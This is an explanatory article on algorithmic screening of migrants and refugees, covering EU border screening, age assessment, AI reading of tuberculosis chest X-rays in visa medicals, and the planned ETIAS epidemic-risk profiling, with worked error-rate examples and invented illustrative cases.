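# Algorithmic health, age and vulnerability screening of migrants and refugees

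## What is screened, and what depends on the result?

Governments and aid agencies check migrants and refugees at several points in a journey, and they increasingly use screening tools to do so. These are formulas, sets of rules or trained models that turn data about a person into a score, category or recommendation. Some are used to detect illness. Others estimate whether someone is under 18, how badly a household needs aid, or whether a person is likely to harm others or abscond (disappear before the authorities have finished with the case). The results affect whether people may travel, where they sleep, whether a state detains them and, in some camps, what food they get.

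Refugees alone numbered 41.6 million at the end of 2025, according to UK for UNHCR's *Refugee facts*. The European Union's new migration rules took effect on 12 June 2026, as Euronews' *EU Migration Pact* (2026) reported. They include a Screening Regulation that requires health, vulnerability, identity and security checks at the border.

### The people

The word migrant has no agreed legal definition. Some people use it for anyone who moves, others only for those who move for work, study or family and not to escape persecution or serious harm. UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, advises against using it to include refugees, because that can undermine their access to specific legal protections. An asylum seeker is a person who seeks international protection, usually one still waiting for a final decision on their claim. A refugee is a person outside their own country who needs international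 protection because they fear persecution, or because armed conflict, violence or serious public disorder threatens their life, physical integrity or freedom. A person who meets that definition is a refugee even before a state recognises them as one, so a border officer may well be screening refugees whom no authority has yet recognised.

An unaccompanied child has no parent or other relative with them, and no other adult who is responsible for their care by law or custom. EU law uses the term "unaccompanied minor" and applies it to people under 18.

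### Four judgements

Health, age, vulnerability and risk are separate judgements, though officials often make them in the same room on the same day. A health judgement concerns disease and the need for treatment. An age judgement is nearly always about whether the person is under 18. UNHCR defines vulnerability as a limited capacity to avoid, resist, cope with or recover from harm, and a finding of vulnerability should bring protection or aid. Risk is the supposed danger that a person will harm others or abscond, and a finding of risk brings restrictions.

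The confusion arises because one fact can inform several judgements. Being under 18 is a finding about age, and it also makes a person vulnerable. Tuberculosis calls for treatment, and it can also justify isolation. *Pre-Arrival Medical Screening and Interventions for Newly Arrived Refugees, Immigrants, and Migrants* (Roy, Mitchell and Stauffer, 2026) explains that mental disorders associated with harmful behaviour count as health conditions that bar entry to the United States. In these cases, a doctor's finding also serves as a risk assessment.

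The judgements also differ in how they can be checked. A laboratory culture can confirm or rule out tuberculosis. Every person has a true age, but often no document to establish it. Vulnerability depends on a person's household and surroundings as well as on the person, and no single test measures it. A risk judgement is a forecast, and a state that detains someone never finds out whether that person would have absconded. Researchers can therefore measure the errors of a tuberculosis tool far more easily than those of a risk tool.

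Under the Screening Regulation, as published by the Council of the EU, qualified medical personnel do the health check, specially trained personnel do the vulnerability check, and authorised officers search databases for security threats. The regulation does not list age assessment as an element of screening. Officials write a date of birth on the screening form and mark whether they have confirmed it or the person has only declared it.

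### From the visa application to the camp

Few people go through every screening point, and the order varies. Yonas, an invented 17-year-old from a country at war, can represent many of the people screened.

Suppose that he first applies for a visa to study in Britain. A visa official decides, and a refusal closes the lawful way in. Palmiotto's *When is a decision automated* (2024) recounts that between 2015 and 2020 the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, supported such decisions with a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three levels of risk and used nationality as a factor. *Automating immigration and asylum* (2023), a survey from Oxford's Refugee Studies Centre, found automated processing of residency and citizenship applications in Norway and, to some extent, in Sweden. Đuković's *Algorithmic Risk in EU Migration and Asylum Governance* (2025) describes automated triage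 in ETIAS, the EU's advance authorisation scheme for travellers who don't need a visa. If an EU state refuses someone a visa on security grounds, border staff who later screen that person can find the refusal in the EU's visa database.

Many long-stay visas also require a medical examination before departure. The International Organization for Migration (IOM), a UN agency, carries out such examinations at the request of receiving governments, according to its *Migration health*. When IOM opened clinics in Bangladesh for long-stay UK visa applicants, it gave a certificate to those who screened negative for tuberculosis and asked those with the disease to seek treatment before applying.

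The US system is more elaborate. As Roy and colleagues describe it, the State Department selects doctors abroad, called panel physicians, to examine everyone who comes as an immigrant or a refugee. A "Class A" condition bars entry until the person has completed treatment or the immigration service has granted a waiver. A "Class B" condition calls only for follow-up after arrival. At 17, Yonas would have a chest X-ray. If it looked suspicious, he would give three sputum samples, and if he had tuberculosis, he would have to finish supervised treatment before travelling. Refugees must also carry a tuberculosis classification, which the CDC, the US public health agency, uses to decide whether to clear them for travel. The doctor's finding can therefore delay a healthy person, and delay a sick person much longer, though the sick person also gets treatment.

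Yonas does not get his visa but travels anyway, loses his passport on the way and comes ashore in southern Europe after a rescue at sea. That puts him in one of the four groups that EU Law Analysis (2024), a legal blog, identifies in the Screening Regulation. The others are people who cross the external border without authorisation, people who ask for asylum at a border post without meeting the entry conditions, and people already staying illegally inside the EU. Under the text from the Council of the EU, national authorities have seven days to screen arrivals at the external border, who may not enter during that time. The next procedure, asylum or return, depends on the result, as does the support the person gets meanwhile. An unaccompanied child must have a representative or another trained person with them, and that person should normally look after no more than thirty children at once.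 If time runs out, the screening ends and staff pass the person on with some checks undone.

If he had crossed the Channel instead, his age would have been the pressing question. An immigration officer who doubts a person's claimed age makes an initial decision to treat them as a child or an adult. According to the Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), officers may treat someone without papers as an adult, with no further inquiry, only if two of them independently find that appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" the person is significantly over 18. In other doubtful cases they treat the person as a child and refer them to a local authority, which often carries out a fuller assessment. A mistake puts either a child among adult strangers or an adult in a children's home or school. The Home Office is testing facial age estimation, software that estimates a person's age from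 a photograph without identifying them, and plans to introduce it at the border in 2027.

Another decision is whether to detain someone, which immigration authorities usually make. The Council of the EU's text defines detention as confinement in a particular place, where the person loses their freedom of movement. The text requires states to keep people available during screening but leaves the means largely to national law. Risk carries the most weight in detention decisions, although vulnerability can count in favour of release.

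Yonas might also have stayed in the region, in a refugee camp. UNHCR or the host government would have registered him there and issued a card, which UNHCR describes as a beneficiary card for rations and other services. Aid agencies then decide who receives food or cash, and some rank households with a formula. He could later enter a resettlement programme from the camp, which would take him back to the panel physician.

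### Rules, formulas and trained models

Some screening tools are fixed rules that people write out in full, such as the rule that every US immigrant visa applicant aged 15 or over has a chest X-ray. Others are statistical formulas, for which analysts choose the factors to include and estimate their weights from data. A proxy means test, for example, predicts a household's spending from traits such as its size and composition. Analysts fit the formula to a survey of households whose spending they know, and anyone who has the formula can then see how much each trait adds to or subtracts from the predicted spending.

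In a machine-learned model, the software finds the patterns itself. According to the Home Office, developers of facial age estimation software collect very large numbers of photographs of people whose ages they know, and the software converts each face into a set of numbers and finds patterns that go with age. It then applies those patterns to a new photograph to estimate the person's age. Because no person wrote the patterns down, an officer cannot explain an estimate by citing a written rule.

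Only some of these tools count as artificial intelligence in law. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) states that AI systems are too varied to list exhaustively. *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that the definition in the EU's AI Act is not meant to cover systems that only execute rules written by people. This distinction helps to determine which duties an authority has, but it matters much less to the person being screened. A crude rule about nationality can lead to a visa refusal as surely as a neural network can, and a study confined to "AI" would miss that rule. In practice, screening also combines the two kinds of system. A trained model may estimate Yonas's age at 19.4, and a fixed rule then classifies that estimate as "adult".

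### Thresholds and errors

A tool's threshold is the number at which its output changes from one class to another. Any threshold produces two kinds of error: false positives, which wrongly place people in the class the screeners are looking for, and false negatives, which wrongly leave people out of it. *NHS population screening explained*, a UK government guide, warns that every screening programme has both.

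Suppose a tool screens 1,000 people, 50 of whom have a certain illness. It gives each person a score from 0 to 100, and staff send everyone who scores 50 or more for further tests. This catches 90% of the ill and correctly clears 70% of the healthy, the minimum targets for a tuberculosis screening test in WHO's *Recommendations for tools for systematic screening for TB disease*. The staff then raise the threshold to 70.

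| | Threshold 50 | Threshold 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 45 | 35 |
| Ill, missed (false negatives) | 5 | 15 |
| Healthy, flagged (false positives) | 285 | 95 |
| Healthy, cleared | 665 | 855 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 45 of 330 (14%) | 35 of 130 (27%) |
| Share of cleared people who are healthy | 665 of 670 (99.3%) | 855 of 870 (98.3%) |

With the higher threshold, 190 fewer healthy people undergo unnecessary tests, but ten more people who are ill are missed. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the staff would need a better tool or better data, such as a sharper X-ray image.

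The last two rows give the predictive value, the chance that a result is right for the person who receives it. At the first threshold, the tool wrongly flags 30% of healthy people, yet 86% of the people it flags are healthy, because healthy people far outnumber ill ones. A positive result is also less likely to be right when the illness is rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 people were ill and the error rates stayed the same, the tool would flag 9 of them along with 297 healthy people, and only about 3% of positive results would be right. An accuracy figure from a hospital ward is therefore a poor guide to how often results will be right for visa applicants, most of whom are healthy.

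Which result counts as "positive" is a matter of choice, and in age assessment this causes confusion. In its public guide, the Home Office calls it a false positive when software judges a child to be over 18. In an internal report obtained by the journalists of Lighthouse Reports, it counted the same mistake under the "False Reject Rate". A challenge age is a threshold set above 18, below which officials still treat a person as a child. Whichever term is used, raising the threshold means that officials treat fewer children as adults and more adults as children. Calculation cannot determine how many mistakes of one kind are as bad as one of the other, so whoever sets the threshold is making a policy decision.

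### The six parts of recourse

The harm done by a wrong result depends partly on whether the person has recourse, meaning a practical way to get the result corrected in time to prevent or repair the harm. Recourse has six parts, and if one is missing, the others may be of little use. The person must know that a result exists and what it affects. They need reasons specific enough to dispute, and access to the evidence, such as an X-ray, a photograph, a score or the household data behind a ration decision. They need enough time to find a document, a doctor or a lawyer before the decision harms them. The reviewer must be independent of whoever made the decision and have the power to change it. Finally, there must be a remedy, such as release, a move to children's housing or repayment of missed aid.

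The EU's screening form supplies only some of the parts. Under the text from the Council of the EU, officials must explain the purpose and possible outcomes of the screening in a language that the person understands or can reasonably be expected to understand, and must make the information on the form available to the person. But they must black out whether the security search produced a hit, which may be the entry the person most needs to contest. Before the form goes to the next authority, the person may say that something in it is wrong, and staff must record the objection, but that provision does not oblige them to correct the entry. Review by a court or another authority becomes possible only in the asylum or return procedure that follows, and by then Yonas may have spent a week in a place he could not leave.

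## How well does AI detect tuberculosis in migrants' chest X-rays?

Tuberculosis usually affects the lungs and spreads through the air, and many people who have it do not feel ill. Receiving countries therefore X-ray many visa applicants and refugees so that doctors can find and treat the disease before departure. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* (Lee, Fox and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US tuberculosis rate in 2021 was 12.5 cases per 100,000 people born abroad and 0.8 per 100,000 born in the country. Asking about symptoms would miss most cases. *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis* (Gelaw, Kik and colleagues, 2023) covered 533 US-bound migrants with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, and only 19 of them had a cough, fever, weight loss or night sweats.

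Computer-aided detection software scores a person's chest X-ray for signs of tuberculosis, whereas epidemic-risk profiling scores travellers without examining them. The best products read X-rays about as well as an expert radiologist, but chest X-rays are a poor guide to who currently has tuberculosis, even when an expert reads them.

### From X-ray to sputum test

The software is a neural network trained on X-rays with known findings. It gives each digital image an abnormality score, from 0 to 100 or 0 to 1 depending on the product. Many products also mark the suspicious area with coloured shading or a box. Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* that staff choose a threshold, and anyone whose X-ray scores above it should give sputum (mucus coughed up from the lungs) for a laboratory test.

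The score is not a percentage chance of having tuberculosis, and a threshold that suits one population may fail in another. To catch about 90% of people with the disease, Gelaw and colleagues had to set the threshold for version 6 of CAD4TB, a Dutch product, at 46 out of 100. Scott and colleagues, who tested version 7 in South African communities, had to set it at 5, while the developer's setting was 50.

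In the US programme, software can only assist. CDC's *Tuberculosis Technical Instructions for Panel Physicians* require a radiologist to interpret every X-ray and the panel physician to review it.

### What a suspicious X-ray costs the applicant

Suppose that Yonas, the invented 17-year-old, applies to move to the United States, and his X-ray looks suspicious although he is healthy. Under the CDC rules, he must give three sputum samples at least 24 hours apart, early in the morning and before eating, while a health worker watches. The laboratory runs a rapid molecular test on the first sample, but a negative result does not clear him, because the laboratory must also try to grow the bacteria from all three samples. It can report a final negative only after six weeks for liquid cultures and eight for solid ones. If two or more cultures are contaminated, he must give three more samples. Once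 he has negative results he may travel, but his clearance lasts three months, compared with six for an applicant with a clear X-ray and no other finding.

If he does have infectious tuberculosis, he must complete supervised treatment before travelling, with a health worker watching him swallow each dose. This might take six months, the example used in the CDC rules. An applicant who refuses supervised treatment and takes the drugs elsewhere must wait a year after finishing them before repeating the examination. In exceptional cases, a person still in treatment can ask the US Department of Homeland Security for a waiver, but the request needs written approval from a US doctor and from the state and local health departments. Australia also defers the visa of anyone with active tuberculosis until treatment is complete, according to Royal Children's Hospital Melbourne's *Offshore health assessment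 and the HAPlite system*.

### The study of US-bound migrants

Gelaw and colleagues, who included IOM and CDC staff, tested three products on X-rays from screenings at 31 IOM centres in 18 countries between October 2014 and December 2017. The products were CAD4TB version 6, Lunit INSIGHT version 4.9.0 from South Korea, and qXR version 2 from the Indian company Qure.ai. None of the manufacturers had seen the images. Two IOM radiologists with ten years' experience of tuberculosis screening each reread half of the X-rays without knowing the software's scores. The sample contained 2,812 people, of whom 1,769 had usable results from laboratory tests for the bacteria.

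The researchers compared the software with two reference standards. Under the radiological standard, a person counted as a tuberculosis case if the radiologist saw signs of active disease or of old, healed disease that might still be active. Under the microbiological standard, a person counted as a case if at least one sputum sample grew the bacteria or, rarely, a molecular test alone found them. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cases that a product flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease that it clears.

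| Product | Specificity at about 90% sensitivity: sputum standard | Specificity at about 90% sensitivity: radiologist standard | Sensitivity at about 70% specificity: sputum standard | Sensitivity at about 70% specificity: radiologist standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit | 54.5% | 45.5% | 81.4% | 80.9% |
| qXR | 32.4% | 37.5% | 67.9% | 70.0% |
| CAD4TB | 23.0% | 54.6% | 61.7% | 84.1% |

No product reached WHO's minimum of 90% sensitivity with 70% specificity, whether judged against the radiologists' readings or the sputum tests. CAD4TB agreed best of all the products with the radiologists and worst with the sputum tests.

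Scars explain much of the difference. Healed tuberculosis leaves scars on the lungs that a radiologist will report, although the person may no longer carry live bacteria. Software that flags these scars agrees with the radiologist, but the result counts as a false positive if a laboratory test finds no bacteria. Gelaw and colleagues suggest that Lunit may be better at finding active disease and CAD4TB at finding old scars, perhaps because the developers trained them on different kinds of labels. Lee and colleagues add that people with normal X-rays seldom get a laboratory test, so developers lack the data to train a model on test results alone. How well most models find tuberculosis depends on how well they spot abnormalities and how often those abnormalities occur with the disease in the population being screened.

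The radiologists did little better when their readings were checked against the sputum tests. They caught 98.3% of the cases but cleared only 13.7% of the people without tuberculosis. When Gelaw and colleagues set each program to catch the same share of cases as the radiologists, Lunit cleared 15.8% of the people without tuberculosis, qXR 12.0% and CAD4TB 6.5%.

These very low figures partly reflect who was in the comparison. IOM had usually collected sputum only from applicants whose first X-ray looked suspicious or who gave doctors another reason to suspect tuberculosis. On rereading, 1,591 of the 1,769 people with laboratory results had suspicious X-rays. The comparison excluded most applicants with clear X-rays because they had no laboratory result. These applicants are the easiest to clear correctly, but any missed cases would also be among them. The study therefore probably understates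 specificity and overstates sensitivity for ordinary applicants. The comparison between software and radiologists is more reliable because both read the same X-rays.

The manufacturers' recommended thresholds are also questionable. qXR detected 56.7% of the people with positive sputum tests at its routine setting and only 26.8% at its "high-risk" setting. Lunit's three settings detected between 72.6% and 84.2%. CAD4TB gave no valid score for 207 people, and the products did not always reject side views of the chest, which they cannot analyse.

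Newer versions are better, but not by enough to change the overall conclusion. In *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2021) tested twelve products on X-rays of 1,032 people from community screening in Vietnam and checked the results against a molecular sputum test. Six matched an expert reader, while several others were far worse. At the expert's sensitivity of 95.5%, version 3 of qXR cleared 48.7% of the people without tuberculosis and the expert cleared 42.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the South African study, Scott and colleagues found that version 7 of CAD4TB had a specificity of 44.9% at 90% sensitivity, again well below the WHO minimum.

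Accuracy also varies between groups. All three products in the IOM study were less accurate in people who had had tuberculosis before, as were six of the seven best products in the Vietnamese test. Codlin and colleagues measured how often qXR gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person with tuberculosis than to a randomly chosen person without it. It did so 86% of the time among people with no history of the disease and 73% of the time among those with one. On the same measure, Scott and colleagues found a similar drop for CAD4TB, from 85% in people without HIV to 76% in people with it. Gelaw and colleagues saw signs of lower accuracy in women, and for Lunit in older people, but their sample was too small to confirm this.

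### How many flagged people have tuberculosis?

In the IOM study's laboratory group, 30% of people had tuberculosis because the researchers deliberately collected many cases. In that group, Lunit's 90.1% sensitivity and 54.5% specificity mean that about 46% of the people it flagged had the disease. Tuberculosis is much rarer among ordinary applicants. Of the 152,012 US-bound applicants whose X-rays Lee and colleagues used to train their own model, 150 (about one in 1,000) had a positive sputum test at that examination.

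The table below applies that rate to 100,000 applicants. The first two columns use Lunit's results from the IOM study at two thresholds. Because the study probably understates specificity, the last column assumes a much better tool, with 90% sensitivity and 93% specificity.

| | Lunit, threshold 0.076 | Lunit, threshold 0.45 | Much better tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tuberculosis, flagged | 90 | 73 | 90 |
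| With tuberculosis, cleared (false negatives) | 10 | 27 | 10 |
| Without tuberculosis, flagged (false positives) | 45,455 | 17,383 | 6,993 |
| Without tuberculosis, cleared | 54,445 | 82,517 | 92,907 |
| Share of flagged people with tuberculosis | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Even with the much better tool, nearly 99% of the people flagged do not have tuberculosis. But the choice of tool and threshold determines whether about 7,000 or 45,000 healthy people have to wait two months for their culture results.

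Human readers also flag far more people than test positive. Radiologists had marked 7,157 of the 152,012 training X-rays as suggestive of tuberculosis. Even if all 150 people with positive sputum tests were in that group, they would make up only 2% of it, although many of the others had tested positive at an earlier examination. Flags were much rarer and more often correct in Oman. *Importance of Tuberculosis Screening of Resident Visa Applicants* reports that only 436 of 501,290 people screened in the Muscat area had suspicious X-rays, and laboratory tests confirmed tuberculosis in 53 of them, or 12%. These figures don't show how many cases the screening missed.

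### What the sputum test can and cannot correct

The sputum test corrects most false positives, but applicants have to wait for the results. A doctor may still diagnose tuberculosis from signs and symptoms when every culture is negative. Under the CDC rules, an applicant with tuberculosis elsewhere in the body and a suspicious chest X-ray must complete treatment even if every culture is negative. The molecular test can also give a false positive in people who have recovered from the disease, because it can detect DNA from dead bacteria. The software also reads these people's X-rays least accurately.

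After a false negative, the applicant normally gives no sputum, so laboratory tests do not catch the error. In the US system, they would give sputum only if they had symptoms, known HIV infection or tuberculosis elsewhere in the body. An applicant whose tuberculosis is missed has no reason to challenge the favourable result, goes without treatment and may infect family members or fellow travellers.

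Neither radiologists nor better software can detect some of these cases, because the disease leaves no visible trace on the X-ray. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* found that, on average across 17 African surveys, 83% of people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis had an abnormal X-ray.

To count missed cases, researchers need information about people with clear X-rays. Stop TB Partnership's *Deploying Artificial Intelligence for TB Screening for the First Time in Nepal* reports that an IOM project, which began using qXR alongside hospital radiologists in August 2021, also gives the molecular test to some people who show no signs of the disease. In *Accuracy of an automated system for tuberculosis detection on chest radiographs*, Melendez, Hogeweg and colleagues (2018) ran an older program on X-rays of all 38,961 people in a British mobile screening database and compared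 its scores with the 87 official notifications of tuberculosis among them. Either design reveals more about missed cases than a study limited to people who already looked ill on an X-ray.

### The case for using it

The strongest argument for the software is the shortage of people to read X-rays. Codlin and colleagues cite a survey in 22 countries with high rates of tuberculosis, in which 59% of programme managers and other local organisers worried about a lack of qualified radiologists. Human readers also vary, and in the Vietnamese test the expert missed 6 of 133 people with tuberculosis while a less experienced clinician missed 24. IOM already uses a centre in Nairobi to read X-rays from remote parts of Africa, but software can produce a score on site, even without an internet connection.

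In South Africa, Scott and colleagues estimated that testing sputum only from people whose X-rays the AI software flagged would cut the cost of finding and treating each case by 20% to 53%, compared with testing everyone, but the share of cases diagnosed would fall from 65% to between 40% and 59%. WHO has recommended the software since 2021 as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over, though Scott and colleagues note that the recommendation is conditional and rests on evidence of very low certainty. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review, concludes that programmes need to set thresholds locally.

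The argument is most persuasive where the alternative is no X-ray reading and a positive result leads to care and does not affect a visa. This is the case in Kakuma refugee camp in Kenya, where the Kenya Red Cross is using CAD4TB with portable X-ray machines. *New Frontiers in TB Control* (2026) gives the camp's tuberculosis rate as 241 per 100,000.

IOM is now trying the software on a larger scale with Qure.ai and the Danish Novo Nordisk Foundation. The programme is to start in Ethiopia, Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda and to screen more than 250,000 migrants and refugees for tuberculosis and some other diseases, according to *IOM and Novo Nordisk*, an announcement from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC). IOM radiologists will review and validate the results, which should catch some of the software's errors if they check the X-rays it clears as carefully as those it flags. The partners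 hope for faster, cheaper and more accurate screening, but no accuracy results from the programme appear to be public yet.

### Checking the radiologists

CDC has explored using AI to check the quality of X-ray readings rather than to judge individual applicants. About 550,000 immigrants and refugees apply to enter the United States each year, and the agency had no way to check readings on that scale. Lee and colleagues, most of whom worked at CDC, trained a model on X-rays from the overseas examinations and tested it on 8,000 others. Measured against the radiologists' readings, the model had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 93%.

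At the screening programme's rate of suspicious X-rays, a radiologist would find possible tuberculosis in only 36% of the X-rays the model flagged. That is too low to justify overruling a radiologist on any one X-ray, and the researchers did not intend the model for individual decisions. With a different threshold, its false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out, so its estimate of the number of suspicious X-rays in the test set was only 2% too low.

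Under the proposed check, CDC would run the model on all the X-rays from a clinic or country and compare its count of suspicious images with the number that the radiologists reported. A gap of more than about 10% would trigger a manual review, starting with the images that radiologists had called normal but the model had scored highest. This could uncover a careless clinic and some of its missed cases. It would not reveal mistakes that the radiologists and the model both made, which can happen because the model learned from radiologists' readings.

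The model was still in testing in 2024, and its status since then is unclear. Lee and colleagues called for a further study with manual review. They could not examine the model's accuracy by age, sex or region because their test images did not represent the screened population.

### Does any country clear applicants automatically?

There is no clear public evidence that any country lets software alone clear a whole immigration medical. US rules do not allow it. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *After your health examinations* says that a case may skip referral to a government doctor if the results show no significant condition. But a panel clinic has already examined the applicant by then, and the department does not say that software makes the decision.

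*Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Ray Classification at Visa Screening Centers in UAE* (2024), published by Qure.ai, describes the use of qXR software to separate normal from abnormal X-rays at 33 radiology centres in the United Arab Emirates. The company reports that, over 1.3 million scans, 99.92% of the images the software classified as normal were normal, judged against radiologists' readings rather than sputum tests. The figure also depends heavily on the share of images that were abnormal, which Qure.ai does not report. If only one image in 1,000 were abnormal, software that classified every image as normal would score 99.9%.

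Kumar (2024), in *Abu Dhabi to ease visa applications with new TB screening process*, reported that the health company M42 would automate the reporting of tuberculosis X-rays for visa applicants in Abu Dhabi and cut radiologists' work by up to 80%. A reduction that large suggests that radiologists would not look at most of the normal X-rays. M42 had tested its tool, AIRIS-TB, on more than a million scans and said that the pilot missed no cases of tuberculosis. That claim is reliable only if the people whom the software cleared were also checked thoroughly for tuberculosis. In its account of the Abu Dhabi centre, M42 described the AI system as still in testing and not yet fully rolled out.

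## Can a traveller be scored as a health risk without an examination?

The EU plans to use the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) to judge whether travellers pose an epidemic risk, based on details such as their nationality, job and city of residence. EU law already allows this, but the system is not yet running. The application form does not ask about travellers' health, whereas tuberculosis screening starts with an image of the applicant's own lungs.

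### Who will need an authorisation?

ETIAS is for people who can visit Europe for a short stay without a visa, such as British and American tourists. It will cover travellers from almost 60 countries who visit any of 30 European ones, according to *Pre-travel Screening of Visa-exempt Visitors for Security and Migration Risks*, a page from eu-LISA, the EU agency that develops the system. Applicants will fill in an online form and pay €20, and most should get an answer within minutes.

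The travel authorisation system is not an asylum procedure, and it doesn't cover Yonas, who needs a visa. But airlines and other carriers will check authorisations before boarding, so a refusal could stop someone from a visa-exempt country from flying to Europe to ask for asylum. People who need visas may face something similar. Karaiskou and Vavoula write in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm Assisted Decision Making* that the EU's revised visa database will also use algorithms to help examine applications.

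ETIAS was not operating in December 2026. The EU had planned to launch it in the last quarter of the year, but the European Commission said in July that it had yet to set a date (Which?, *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*). There was still no date in mid-October, and Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, thought a start before 2027 unlikely. The EU has promised several months' notice, which rules out an unannounced start in the meantime. ETIAS is delayed because the Entry/Exit System, the EU's new biometric border database, has to be stable first. That system went live in April 2026, with software faults and long queues.

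### What the screening rules contain

The legal basis is Article 33 of the ETIAS regulation, which defines the screening rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling". The software compares each application with a set of risk indicators, which point to a security risk, a risk of illegal immigration or a "high epidemic risk". As Article 33 describes it, the comparison produces a match or no match, not a numerical score.

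Officials write the indicators in three stages. The Commission first defines the risks in general terms. For epidemics it relies on information from member states, risk assessments by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) and outbreak reports from the World Health Organization. It then specifies the particular risks in a second legal act and must review them at least every six months. Finally, the ETIAS Central Unit, an office within the EU border agency Frontex, turns those risks into indicators. Each indicator uses one or more of these facts:

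- age range, sex and nationality
- country and city of residence
- level of education (primary, secondary, higher or none)
- current occupation, by job group

The list has no place for symptoms, vaccinations, recent journeys or contact with someone who is ill.

The Commission may also use ETIAS's own statistics, including unusually high rates of refusal on epidemic grounds for a particular group. This could become circular, because if an indicator leads officials to refuse many people from one city, those refusals become evidence that people from that city are a risk, even if none of them was infected.

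### From an address to a refusal

Suppose that Grace, a 34-year-old American teacher, lives abroad in a city of 500,000 people. The WHO reports an outbreak of a serious infection in the city, and the Central Unit writes an indicator covering adults who live there. Grace is healthy, but when she applies for an authorisation to spend a holiday in Spain and enters her address, the software matches her to the indicator.

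Francesca Tassinari, a specialist in EU data protection law, describes what would happen next in *The Processing of Health-Related Data* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025). Staff at the Central Unit first check the match to remove false positives. If they check only whether Grace's details fit the indicator, the match will stand, because she does live in the city. Her application then goes to the ETIAS National Unit of the country responsible for it. Officials there may ask for more information, such as hospital invoices or a vaccination certificate, or invite her to an interview before deciding whether to grant the authorisation. Which? puts the limit at 14 days if officials need more information and 30 if they want an interview. The National Unit can later annul or revoke Grace's authorisation if it finds that she never met the conditions or no longer does.

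No one has examined Grace. The WHO's report concerned a city, and the Central Unit turned it into a description of a group. The software then attached that description to Grace, who now has to show officials that it is wrong in her case. Tassinari points out that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, information inferred from a person's health risk counts as health data even if it is untrue. A National Unit that refuses Grace as an epidemic risk has made a judgement about her as an individual, even if her address shows only possible exposure, not her actual health.

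Such a judgement would usually be wrong if it meant that she was infected. Suppose 200 of the city's 500,000 residents, or one in 2,500, are infected. If 2,500 adult residents apply to travel, and they are as likely to be infected as anyone else in the city, the indicator will flag about one infected person and 2,499 uninfected ones. The share of infected applicants may be even lower, since seriously ill people seldom travel for holidays. The outcome then depends on whether the National Unit can identify the infected applicant among those flagged.

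These numbers are invented. No real error rate is available for the epidemic-risk rules, because ETIAS has not processed any applications and neither Frontex nor eu-LISA appears to have published test results.

### The public-health case

A serious argument for the rules is that infections travel with people, and someone who lives in the middle of an outbreak is more likely to have been exposed. An indicator that names one city is also much narrower than a ban on travel from a whole country. It could be narrower still if it covered only health workers or another job group with high exposure. Officials could also ask for a vaccination certificate weeks before the flight, while the traveller still has time to get one.

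The main weakness is timing. Which? expects an authorisation to last three years, or until the passport expires, but many outbreaks are over in months. Grace's address on the day she applies is weak evidence of whether she will be infectious on a trip the following year. A neighbour who got an authorisation before the outbreak could fly at its peak, unless officials revoked it. The Commission can revise the risks more often than every six months, but each revision needs a new legal act, and an outbreak can spread a long way in the meantime.

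The rules would also miss many exposed people who could carry the infection as easily as Grace. A tourist who spent last week in her city but lives elsewhere would not match, because the indicators cover residence and not recent travel. A Spanish citizen who lives next door to her would not match either, because EU citizens don't need an authorisation.

Some of the permitted facts are much more useful than others. City of residence and occupation can affect exposure, and age matters for some diseases. A person's level of education probably adds little, except as a rough sign of poverty.

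The indicators would work best when an outbreak is confined to a small area and a vaccination certificate is good evidence of protection against the disease. But in that case the EU could ask every traveller from the area for the certificate, without using a profile. A match could therefore justify asking Grace about her health, but it is too weak to justify a refusal by itself.

### Discrimination and health data

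Article 33 requires the indicators to be "targeted and proportionate". The Central Unit may never base an indicator solely on sex or age. It also may not use information that reveals, among other things, a person's race, colour, ethnic or social origin, language, religion, political opinions, disability or sexual orientation.

Nationality and city of residence are not on the list of banned facts, and the wording seems to allow an indicator based on either one alone. Both can stand in for ethnic origin, for instance where nearly everyone in a city belongs to one ethnic group. A court might decide that such an indicator "reveals" ethnic origin and is therefore unlawful, but the text is unclear on this. Applicants may have a stronger argument under the requirement that indicators be targeted, because an indicator that covers a whole country is hard to defend if the outbreak affects only one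 city.

Chris Jones of the civil liberties group Statewatch expects the rules to "reinforce the existing racist and discriminatory profiling that takes place at borders", as quoted in Statewatch's *What happens if I'm rejected for an Etias* (2024). He made this prediction while the rules were still being written. Researchers would need to see the indicators and the refusal rates for each group to test it.

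According to Tassinari, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, noticed that officials infer health data throughout the ETIAS procedure, although the form never asks for any. She says this happens first when officials develop and test the indicators, which may involve personal data that is not anonymised. She argues that they should at least replace names and other identifiers with codes. It happens again when an application matches an epidemic indicator, or when officials annul or revoke an authorisation.

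The GDPR generally prohibits the use of health data. It makes an exception for public health, but only if the law provides "suitable and specific measures" to protect the people concerned. Tassinari concludes that the ETIAS regulation does not meet this requirement because it contains no special rules for health data. She also doubts that applicants will know that officials are using health data about them. The regulation requires officials to inform applicants of their data rights when collecting their data, but Grace never supplies the health information, which officials infer later.

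### Who checks the rules?

Two boards advise on the rules. The ETIAS Screening Board is made up of representatives from the National Units, Frontex and the EU police agency Europol (Riehle 2024, *First Report of ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board Available*). The Central Unit must consult this board before writing, changing or deleting an indicator.

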